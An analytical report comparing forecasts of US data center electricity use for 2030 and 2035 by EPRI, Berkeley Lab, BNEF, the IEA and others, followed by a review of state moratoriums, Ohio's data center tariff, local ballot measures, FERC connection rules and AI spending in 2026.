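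Each estimate uses the same list of projects, so changing the assumptions about completion is enough to move the result from 380 to 790 TWh. EPRI also considers how quickly new sites reach full power a major uncertainty.

The new projections are about 60% higher than EPRI's from 2024, mainly because developers announced or started so many projects in the preceding 18 months. BNEF revised its forecast in July for much the same reason.

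### Berkeley Lab's equipment count

Smith and colleagues don't use project announcements at all. Their model has five main steps:

1. They take shipment forecasts from market research firms. Shipments of AI chips rise from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, and shipments of all servers from 5.9 million to 10.6 million.
2. They assign the AI chips to servers. By 2030, all the most advanced GPUs go into servers that hold four each.
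3. They add up the servers in service, assuming that an AI server lasts five years. The result for 2030 is nearly 19 million AI servers and 29.6 million conventional ones.
4. They estimate each server's average power over the year, including the time it spends idle.
5. They add storage and networking equipment, then multiply by PUE to include cooling and electrical losses.

The fourth step has a large effect. For example, an AI server rated at 10 kilowatts might draw 7 when working (an illustrative figure) and 2 when idle. The laboratory assumes that training servers have an average computing load of 80%, so this one would average 6 kilowatts. It assumes a load of only 20% for inference servers in 2030, so the same machine would average 3 kilowatts. If the inference load were 30% and the idle draw 3 kilowatts, the average would be 4.2 kilowatts.

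Changing those two assumptions for all inference servers raises the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh. No other change that the team tested on its own has as large an effect. Cutting chip shipments by 15% lowers the total to 578 TWh, and shortening the average life from five years to four lowers it to 590. Adding 15% more custom chips, such as those Google designs for itself, raises it to 664. The full range of 521 to 843 TWh combines all the extreme values, as in the laboratory's 2024 report.

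Some of the model's simplifications probably make the estimate too high. The shipment data gives only worldwide totals for custom chips, and the central case assumes they are all in the United States, although Google rents out its chips in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that a shortage of grid power leaves chips idle until a building is ready for them.

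However, the shipment data ends in November 2025, before much of the latest increase in spending. The five largest technology companies were expected to raise capital expenditure by another 75% in 2026, from more than $400 billion, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

### The other forecasts

Carter and colleagues started from a "middle-of-the-road" estimate from September 2025 rather than counting projects or chips. In that estimate, data center demand nearly doubles between 2024 and 2030. For their high case, they raised the annual growth rate by 30% through 2030 and 25% through 2035, because recent forecasts had exceeded the highest ones from a year earlier.

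Rhodium's numbers are therefore a weak independent check on BNEF. Carter and colleagues plot their two paths against estimates from other analysts, including BNEF, Berkeley Lab, EPRI and the investment banks Goldman Sachs, Citi and Jefferies. The highest and lowest of those estimates for 2030 differ by more than the current electricity demand of California and Florida combined.

The IEA has the lowest central forecast for 2030. In February 2026 it expected US electricity use to grow by more than 420 TWh over five years, with data centers responsible for about half of that growth. This is consistent with the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025), which forecast that US data centers would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. Smith and colleagues put the IEA's resulting 2030 total for US data centers at roughly 430 TWh.

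In April 2026, the IEA left its forecast for worldwide data center electricity use almost unchanged, at 950 TWh in 2030. It acknowledged the boom in investment but said shortages of chips and energy equipment made faster growth less likely in the near term. It also expects data centers to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. BNEF's base case seems to require about 21 GW by then, so the two organizations may agree more about gas than about total demand.

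The US forecasts are hard to reconcile with the IEA's worldwide total, of which the IEA attributes 45% to the US. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would be 68% of that total. BNEF's 12% corresponds to about 580 TWh, or 61% of the total, if its 118 GW of data centers run at the 56% utilization estimated earlier.

EIA's long-term outlook is lower still. In its two main cases for data centers, servers use 446 and 818 TWh in 2050, according to EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026). In Berkeley Lab's central case, US servers use about 425 TWh in 2030, before cooling, so EIA's baseline reaches a similar level 20 years later. This is partly because EIA assumes servers will become much more efficient after 2040, with average power draw falling by 10% every three years on top of the historical trend.

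EIA says its baseline "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases". It used to call this the Reference case, but changed the name because people kept treating it as a forecast. EIA's short-term forecast is more useful here, although it doesn't separate data centers from other commercial customers. EIA expects total US consumption to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, and commercial consumption to grow by 3.7% and 2.8% in those years, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

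### The same electricity can give different shares

Berkeley Lab forecasts higher data center electricity use than BNEF, but a slightly lower share of US electricity (11.8% versus 12%), because it divides by a larger national total.

Smith and colleagues use a total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) that implies electricity use outside data centers will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. That is 3.7% a year, well above the growth the EIA expects in total electricity use, including data centers, in 2026 and 2027. The IEA's figures imply that electricity use outside data centers will grow by only about 210 TWh over five years.

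NERC's total may include more data centers than the laboratory counts. Smith and colleagues say their calculation assumes the two are consistent. If they aren't, some of the 926 TWh is really data center demand, and the 11.8% is too low.

The comparison is fairer if every forecast assumes the same electricity use by customers other than data centers. BNEF's earlier figures imply that these customers will use about 4,230 TWh in 2030, and the last column below applies that number to each forecast.

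| Forecast for 2030 | Data center use | Published share | Share on a common basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, low | 380 TWh | 9% | 8% |
| IEA | about 430 TWh | – | 9% |
| BNEF | about 580 TWh | 12% | 12% |
| Smith and colleagues | 649 TWh | 11.8% | 13% |
| 451 Research | 728 TWh | – | 15% |
| EPRI, high | 790 TWh | 17% | 16% |

Rhodium's shares need a different adjustment because they are percentages of electricity generation rather than consumption. Power plants generated about 8% more electricity than customers used in 2025, partly because power lines lose some of it. As shares of consumption, Rhodium's 10% and 14% for 2030 become about 11% and 15%.

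Of the five central forecasts, IEA's and Rhodium's are then lower than BNEF's, and Berkeley Lab's and 451 Research's are higher. At the same 56% utilization, the AI chip scenario from BNEF, with about 160 GW in 2030, would use roughly as much electricity as EPRI's high case.

### Why the gigawatt figures are further apart

In gigawatts, BNEF's forecast no longer looks like a middle one. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, gives three cases ranging from 56 to 132 GW in 2030, so BNEF's 118 GW is close to the top of that range. Smith and colleagues forecast 148 GW. Utility Dive reported that S&P expects more than 180 GW.

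EPRI's figure is the capacity of the computing equipment alone, while Berkeley Lab's is the size of the requested grid connections, assuming 50% utilization. At 60% utilization, the same 649 TWh would need only 123 GW.

Dividing each forecast's electricity use by its capacity gives an implied utilization of 77% in EPRI's low case, 68% in its high case, and about 56% for BNEF. Part of the difference arises because EPRI counts cooling in its electricity use but not in its capacity. If BNEF's 118 GW ran at 68% utilization, as in EPRI's high case, it would use about 700 TWh, and BNEF's forecast for data centers' share of US electricity in 2030 would be 14% instead of 12%.

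S&P forecasts at least 53% more data center capacity than BNEF, but its subsidiary 451 Research forecasts only about 26% more electricity use. If S&P's 180 GW and 451 Research's 728 TWh a year belong to the same forecast, data centers would use about 46% of their capacity on average.

EPRI has also published a second set of gigawatt figures, in a slide by Scott that gives 45 GW for the low case and 94 GW for the high one. These roughly match the average power that data centers would draw over the year, not their capacity. BNEF's average draw in 2030 would be about 66 GW, near the middle of EPRI's range. BNEF's 118 GW is a capacity figure, so comparing it with the slide would wrongly place BNEF well above EPRI's high case.

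Comparing the forecasts' starting points also requires caution. 451 Research's 64.4 GW for 2025 would be more than 13% of US electricity if data centers drew that much all year, over twice any other estimate. At 46% utilization, it comes to about 260 TWh, or 6%, close to BNEF's 5.9% for mid-2026.

Different starting years also distort comparisons of growth. Berkeley Lab expects consumption in 2030 to be 3.4 times its 2024 level. BNEF expects lower consumption in 2030 than Berkeley Lab does, but its estimates imply a multiple of 4.1 because it starts from a lower figure for 2024, about 140 TWh. Measured from mid-2026, BNEF's multiple is 2.3.

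The effect of cryptocurrency mining is harder to assess. EPRI includes mining, unlike Berkeley Lab, yet its estimate for 2024 is no higher than Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh. EPRI must therefore have a lower figure for other data centers, which roughly offsets the mining it includes. Mining probably matters more in the comparison with 451 Research, whose figure for grid power is well above BNEF's figure for capacity.

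### The forecast for 2035

BNEF forecasts that data centers' share of US electricity will rise by eight percentage points between 2030 and 2035, compared with two points in Rhodium's baseline and four in its high case. BNEF's forecast is below Rhodium's high case in 2030 but above it in 2035.

Rhodium's 2035 figure of 18% is a share of US electricity generation. It equals about 19% of consumption, one point below BloombergNEF's forecast of 20%. Rhodium's baseline converts to 13% of consumption, and the difference in measures doesn't explain that seven-point gap with BloombergNEF.

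EPRI deliberately ends its forecast at 2030. It says that project schedules and computer hardware plans give some view of the next three to five years, but that growth after 2030 will probably depend on future announcements. Smith and colleagues also end their forecast at 2030 and warn that chip forecasts become much less certain beyond the six months to two years that orders cover.

The 2030 forecasts from Berkeley Lab and the IEA can still be used to test whether BNEF's 2035 level is extreme. By the earlier estimate, BNEF's 20% share is about 1,140 TWh. To reach that level from Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh in 2030, data centers would need to grow 12% a year, a little over half the 21% annual growth the lab expects before 2030. From the IEA's 430 TWh, they would need to grow more than 21% a year. BNEF's forecast therefore allows for a considerable slowdown after 2030 if Berkeley Lab is right about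 that year, but requires very fast growth if the IEA is.

The IEA says data centers could use more electricity after 2030 than its outlook projects, once companies have invested enough to relieve the shortages and if energy-intensive uses of AI spread quickly.

EIA's projections are much lower than BNEF's. In EIA's highest case, data centers use 818 TWh in 2050, excluding cooling and other overhead. Adding that overhead, at the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.36 that Berkeley Lab expects in 2030, brings the total to about 1,110 TWh, approximately what BNEF expects in 2035. EIA projects that data centers and electric vehicles together will account for between 10% and 25% of US electricity demand in 2050, while BNEF expects data centers alone to reach 20% by 2035.

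### Do the forecasts share the same mistake?

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence that they are right if they all rely on the same announcements, which include duplicate requests for the same data center. Carter and colleagues say that forecasts based on grid connection requests are too high.

A completion rate can correct for duplicates, but only if developers keep behaving as they did before. Suppose a developer wants one data center of 500 megawatts and asks three utilities for power, so the utilities' lists contain 1,500 megawatts in total. A forecaster who knows that developers usually finish a third of what they propose would correctly get 500 megawatts. If developers start asking five utilities, the lists contain 2,500 megawatts, and the same one-third rate gives 833, which is two-thirds too high.

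Developers probably do make more duplicate requests now, because power is scarce and an early place in the queue is valuable. Duplicates affect EPRI and BNEF less than utilities, because EPRI and BNEF track projects nationwide, and a project under construction has only one site. EPRI's medium case includes only 10% of the projects in early planning, where most duplicates should be. Its high case includes 30%, so duplicates could inflate it more.

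Grid Strategies estimated in 2025 that data centers would add 65 GW of load by 2030. That is 28% below the utilities' 90 GW, which suggests how large a correction to their forecast might be. BNEF now expects developers to add 71 GW between 2026 and 2030. The measures aren't identical, but BNEF's figure is much closer to Grid Strategies' estimate than to the utilities' forecast.

Shipments offer a better test because each server can be installed at only one site. Using newer shipment data, Smith and colleagues expect consumption of 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the laboratory's 2024 range of 325 to 580 TWh. Over roughly the same period, EPRI raised its project-based projections by about 60%, and they are now broadly consistent with the laboratory's 2024 equipment-based estimates. If duplicate projects explained most of the increase, EPRI's projections should now be well above the laboratory's.

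Results for 2025 are also evidence against a large upward bias in near-term forecasts, since 451 Research and BNEF both forecast too low. In June 2025, 451 Research forecast that data centers would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year, and its later count was 11% higher.

The equipment method avoids counting duplicate sites but still produces a wide range of forecasts. The market research firm IDC has cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half since Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, but the lab's electricity forecast stayed steady, partly because the chips are becoming larger and draw more power. The IEA uses a similar method and gets a total one-third lower, which Smith and colleagues attribute to different assumptions about shipments.

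The two methods are also not fully independent, because chip orders and construction projects both depend on technology companies' spending plans. A fall in AI investment would make the EPRI, Berkeley Lab and BNEF forecasts all too high, even if no project had been counted twice.

Double counting is a bigger concern for 2035 because BNEF's forecast for the 2030s relies more on early-stage projects. BNEF's AI chip scenario is the only one of these shipment-based projections that extends past 2030, and it does not account for limits on power.

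## Local bans, connection rules and delays from July to December 2026

A week before BNEF published its forecast, New York became the first state to pause large data centers. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stops the state's environmental agency from issuing certain permits to any data center able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

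Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes this as a delay to new construction, but the terms are narrower:

- The order covers only discretionary state environmental permits, the kind officials can refuse. Towns and counties can keep issuing their own permits, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.
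- It applies to expansions as well as new sites, unless the state had already accepted the permit application as complete.
- It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research.
- It lasts until the state finishes a study of data centers' effects on energy, water and air. The governor's press release, in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, says this will take up to a year. Foley & Lardner point out that the order itself has no fixed deadline.

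In June, New York's grid operator was reviewing 24 data center proposals totaling 9 GW, according to Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*. If developers finished all 9 GW at an even pace over ten years, a one-year delay would lower national data center capacity in 2035 by about 1 GW. The real effect is probably smaller, because many of the proposals would have failed anyway. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted development at $10 billion, which would pay for far less than 9 GW, so few of the projects may have been close to construction.

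The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that would impose a one-year pause on permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it because of her own order. Gadget Review reported that her deadline to decide was in December.

Latitude Media reported that fifteen state legislatures had considered temporary data center bans by July, and that nearly half of those efforts had already failed. The count doesn't include the capacity planned in those states, so the number of gigawatts the bans could affect is unknown. A temporary ban mainly delays projects, though a developer with a choice of sites may build in another state instead of waiting.

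### What Ohio's tariff did to the pipeline

Financial requirements can remove projects from a utility's list without any ban. BNEF's main example is AEP Ohio, also known as Ohio Power, a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power (AEP). Ohio's regulator approved new terms for AEP Ohio's data center customers on 9 July 2025.

The terms apply to new loads above 25 megawatts, including expansions of existing sites, according to the law firm Vorys. A customer must pay for up to 85% of the capacity in its contract even if it uses less, compared with 65% under the old terms. It must also post more collateral. Contracts last 12 years, with a four-year ramp-up, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Developers who leave early pay exit fees.

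The utility then asked developers to commit in stages:

1. It started with more than 30 GW of interest from developers.
2. It gave them 45 days to request an engineering study and pay a fee. They did so for 36 sites totaling 13 GW.
3. It studied those sites together and offered contracts. Developers signed for 5.6 GW, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

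BNEF's figure of 13 GW comes from the second stage. Ohio Power had already reported it to the state in September 2025, according to S&P Global, and the smaller total was public by February 2026. The tariff therefore filtered out more than BNEF's example suggests, because only 19% of the original interest led to a contract.

Ohio Power also had 12.2 GW of data center contracts from before the tariff. Adding the 5.6 GW brings the total to almost 18 GW, which the utility expects to come online by 2035. Its peak demand from all customers in recent years was 8 to 10.5 GW, so even the filtered list would greatly increase demand.

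The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which challenged the tariff in court, says Ohio Power never used the 30 GW for planning and hadn't lowered its actual forecast. An AEP presentation to PJM (2025) supports the first point. AEP multiplied the 13 GW of study requests by the 85% minimum payment and proposed adding 11.1 GW to the demand forecast.

That calculation mistakes a payment rule for a completion rate. The 85% is the share of its contracted capacity that a customer has to pay for, and it doesn't measure how likely the customer is to sign a contract. Developers later signed for about half of the 11.1 GW. New Project Media reported that Ohio Power's reduced figure would now go into PJM's transmission planning, which should correct at least part of the error.

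### What Ohio implies for other pipelines

Applying the 19% to BNEF's national pipeline would be unfair, because the pipeline includes projects that already have contracts or are under construction. A better comparison adds Ohio Power's earlier contracts to both the contracted capacity and the total. If the original 30 GW didn't include them, Ohio Power ended up with contracts for about 18 GW out of 42 GW, or 42%.

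BNEF's figures for Texas imply a national pipeline of roughly 250 GW. If developers finished 42% of that, they would add about 106 GW, and the US would have 153 GW of data centers in 2035, compared with the 194 GW that BNEF forecasts.

This calculation has errors in both directions. Some developers who sign contracts will never build, which would lower the result. Developers who left Ohio Power's list may have moved to another utility or decided to generate their own power, so their projects would still count in a national forecast. Developers will also announce new projects that open before 2035.

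Howland (2026) reported on 29 October, in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, that AEP's contracted large loads had risen 22% to 84 GW. About two-thirds of the increase came from a single 10.4 GW data center in Ohio, which is nearly twice the combined capacity of all the contracts developers had signed under the tariff by February.

*PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026) reports that SB Energy is developing the project, which includes about 10.2 GW of gas-fired generation. If it succeeds, the project would provide 7% of the growth BNEF expects nationwide by 2035, but it also makes the pipeline more dependent on one decision.

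AEP's 84 GW covers several states and isn't limited to data centers, but it equals more than half of the national growth in BNEF's base case. Ohio's strict financial terms haven't stopped AEP's companywide list from growing. The tariff is good evidence that utilities' lists of early inquiries are inflated, but weaker evidence that BNEF's forecast is too high.

### The ballot measures of 3 November

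Ohio also had about half of the local votes on data centers in the November elections. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and 21 were in Ohio (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Voters sided with limits on data centers in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

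The results are less uniform than that count suggests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists what each measure would do:

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning, voter approval or financial guarantee rules | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements against data centers | 2 |
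| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps to allow data centers | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood) | 1 |

Nine of the 40 results were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. At most 20 measures directly stop some kind of data center, and three of those expire after six months.

Some partial bans are nearly as strict as full ones. Trapnell reports that four Ohio communities banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, which rules out almost all large AI facilities. He counts five outright bans in the state, while Bonatesta counts three, probably because she classifies bans with narrow exceptions as partial.

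Neither count includes the affected projects' capacity. If each of the 20 bans and moratoriums stopped one 500-megawatt data center (a size chosen for illustration), the total would be 10 GW, about 5% of BNEF's forecast for 2035. Many of these communities may have had no such project, and a developer who loses a site can look for another nearby. But the developer would have to secure land, permits and power again, which can take years.

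The votes may matter more as a sign of what other places will do. Voters had favored limits in all six local measures earlier in 2026. Bonatesta lists three more measures for December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centers.

### New federal connection rules

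Federal regulators are trying to connect data centers faster. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The orders don't cover ERCOT. FERC asked for quicker studies, protection against shifting costs to other transmission customers, and new kinds of service for customers who can reduce their use when lines are full. It left retail rates and power plant approvals to the states.

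The first deadline was 17 August, but grid operators could ask for up to 90 more days (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). Patel (2026) reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five of the six operators submitted changes in November.

Before then, FERC had rejected most of an earlier PJM plan. PJM wanted to cut power first to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation to the grid. On 9 October, FERC objected that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision also blocked an interim service that could have let some data centers connect before the grid was ready to supply them fully.

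PJM filed a new plan on 16 November. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that it would study large customers and power plants in a single one-year review. At present, PJM has no queue for large customers, according to PJM. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) adds these details:

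- The time for studies would fall from two years to one.
- Developers would have to meet stricter financial requirements, and meet them earlier, to discourage speculative projects.
- Large customers could get interim service while utilities upgrade the grid.
- States would see how much of the cost of new lines comes from data centers, so they could bill them for it.

PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Its announcement doesn't include an estimate of how much data center capacity the plan would add. Under the earlier estimate, data center capacity in PJM could grow from 16 GW to about 63 GW by 2035, or almost 5 GW a year. If every project opened a year sooner, PJM would have roughly 5 GW more in 2035.

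That is close to the most the change could do. A shorter study doesn't help a project that is waiting for a transformer, a power line or a power plant. Stricter financial requirements would shorten the list of projects, even if they helped the remaining ones open sooner.

BloombergNEF reviewed rules like these in 17 markets for its November report and found most too new to judge. It found stronger evidence for financial commitments than for other requirements, citing Ohio Power. Ohio's figures show that the list got shorter, but not that the remaining data centers connected any faster, which is what BNEF's forecast depends on. BNEF found minimal evidence that strict requirements for a project's maturity, another common way to filter applications, speed up connections.

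### Were half of the data centers planned for 2026 late or canceled?

Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the data center projects planned for 2026 would be delayed. This appears to be the source of the claim that close to half would be late or canceled, which uses the top of the range and adds cancellations to a forecast of delays.

Delays affect BNEF's forecast much less than cancellations do. If half of the 16 GW that developers planned for 2026 opened late, developers would have to add nearly 16 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, rather than 14 GW, to reach BNEF's 118 GW. The delayed projects would supply 8 GW of those four years' additions. If developers canceled the same 8 GW, they would need other projects to replace it, and few projects that start now could open by 2030.

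A one-time delay in 2026 would hardly affect data center capacity in 2035. But if every data center opened a year later than BNEF expects throughout the decade, capacity in 2035 would be about 179 GW, 15 GW below the forecast.

The full count of completions for 2026 won't be available until after the year ends. In 2025, the latest year with an annual figure, developers added 11 or 12 GW. Cancellations are harder to count, because developers don't always announce them and a project that disappears from one utility's list may reappear on another's. GlobalData found that most projects announced in 2025 hadn't reached construction, but projects that new can still be on schedule.

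### Spending and the fall in AI shares

Technology companies' spending showed little sign of slowing in 2026. By October, the four hyperscalers' plans for the year, as reported by Fortune, totaled as much as $740 billion, up from the $700 billion expected in July. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by these companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years.

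At $50 billion per gigawatt including chips (a round number for illustration), $740 billion would pay for about 15 GW. This is close to the yearly growth in BNEF's US base case, but the two aren't equivalent, because the hyperscalers spend some of the money abroad, on replacing old equipment, and on things other than data centers. Other developers also spend their own money. Still, the calculation suggests that BNEF's forecast requires spending to stay near the 2026 level for a decade, unless data centers become much cheaper.

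AI shares dropped sharply in October and November, partly because investors doubted the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices don't stop projects that are already funded, so the drop should have little effect on construction in 2026 and 2027.

The risk is greater for later projects, especially those by smaller companies. Hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction from their existing businesses, while other developers usually have to borrow or find investors. BNEF expects those other developers to add about 110 GW by 2035. If a lack of financing stopped a fifth of that, the national total would fall by 22 GW, to 172 GW. The one-fifth figure is hypothetical, and the drop in share prices is not a reliable basis for estimating the actual fraction. Hyperscalers might take over some of the abandoned sites.

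### BNEF's figures since July

BNEF hasn't publicly announced a change to its US capacity forecast since July. Its November report on grid policy instead forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity. The 20% forecast for the United States is almost three times that share.

The closest thing to an updated US number is in BNEF's clean energy outlook, published the same month, which forecasts that data centers will draw an average of 120 GW in 2035. That is about 1,050 TWh over the year, or 45% of the worldwide total. If everyone else uses as much electricity as in the earlier estimates, data centers' share would be about 19%. Rounding or a different assumption about other customers could easily explain the difference from 20%.
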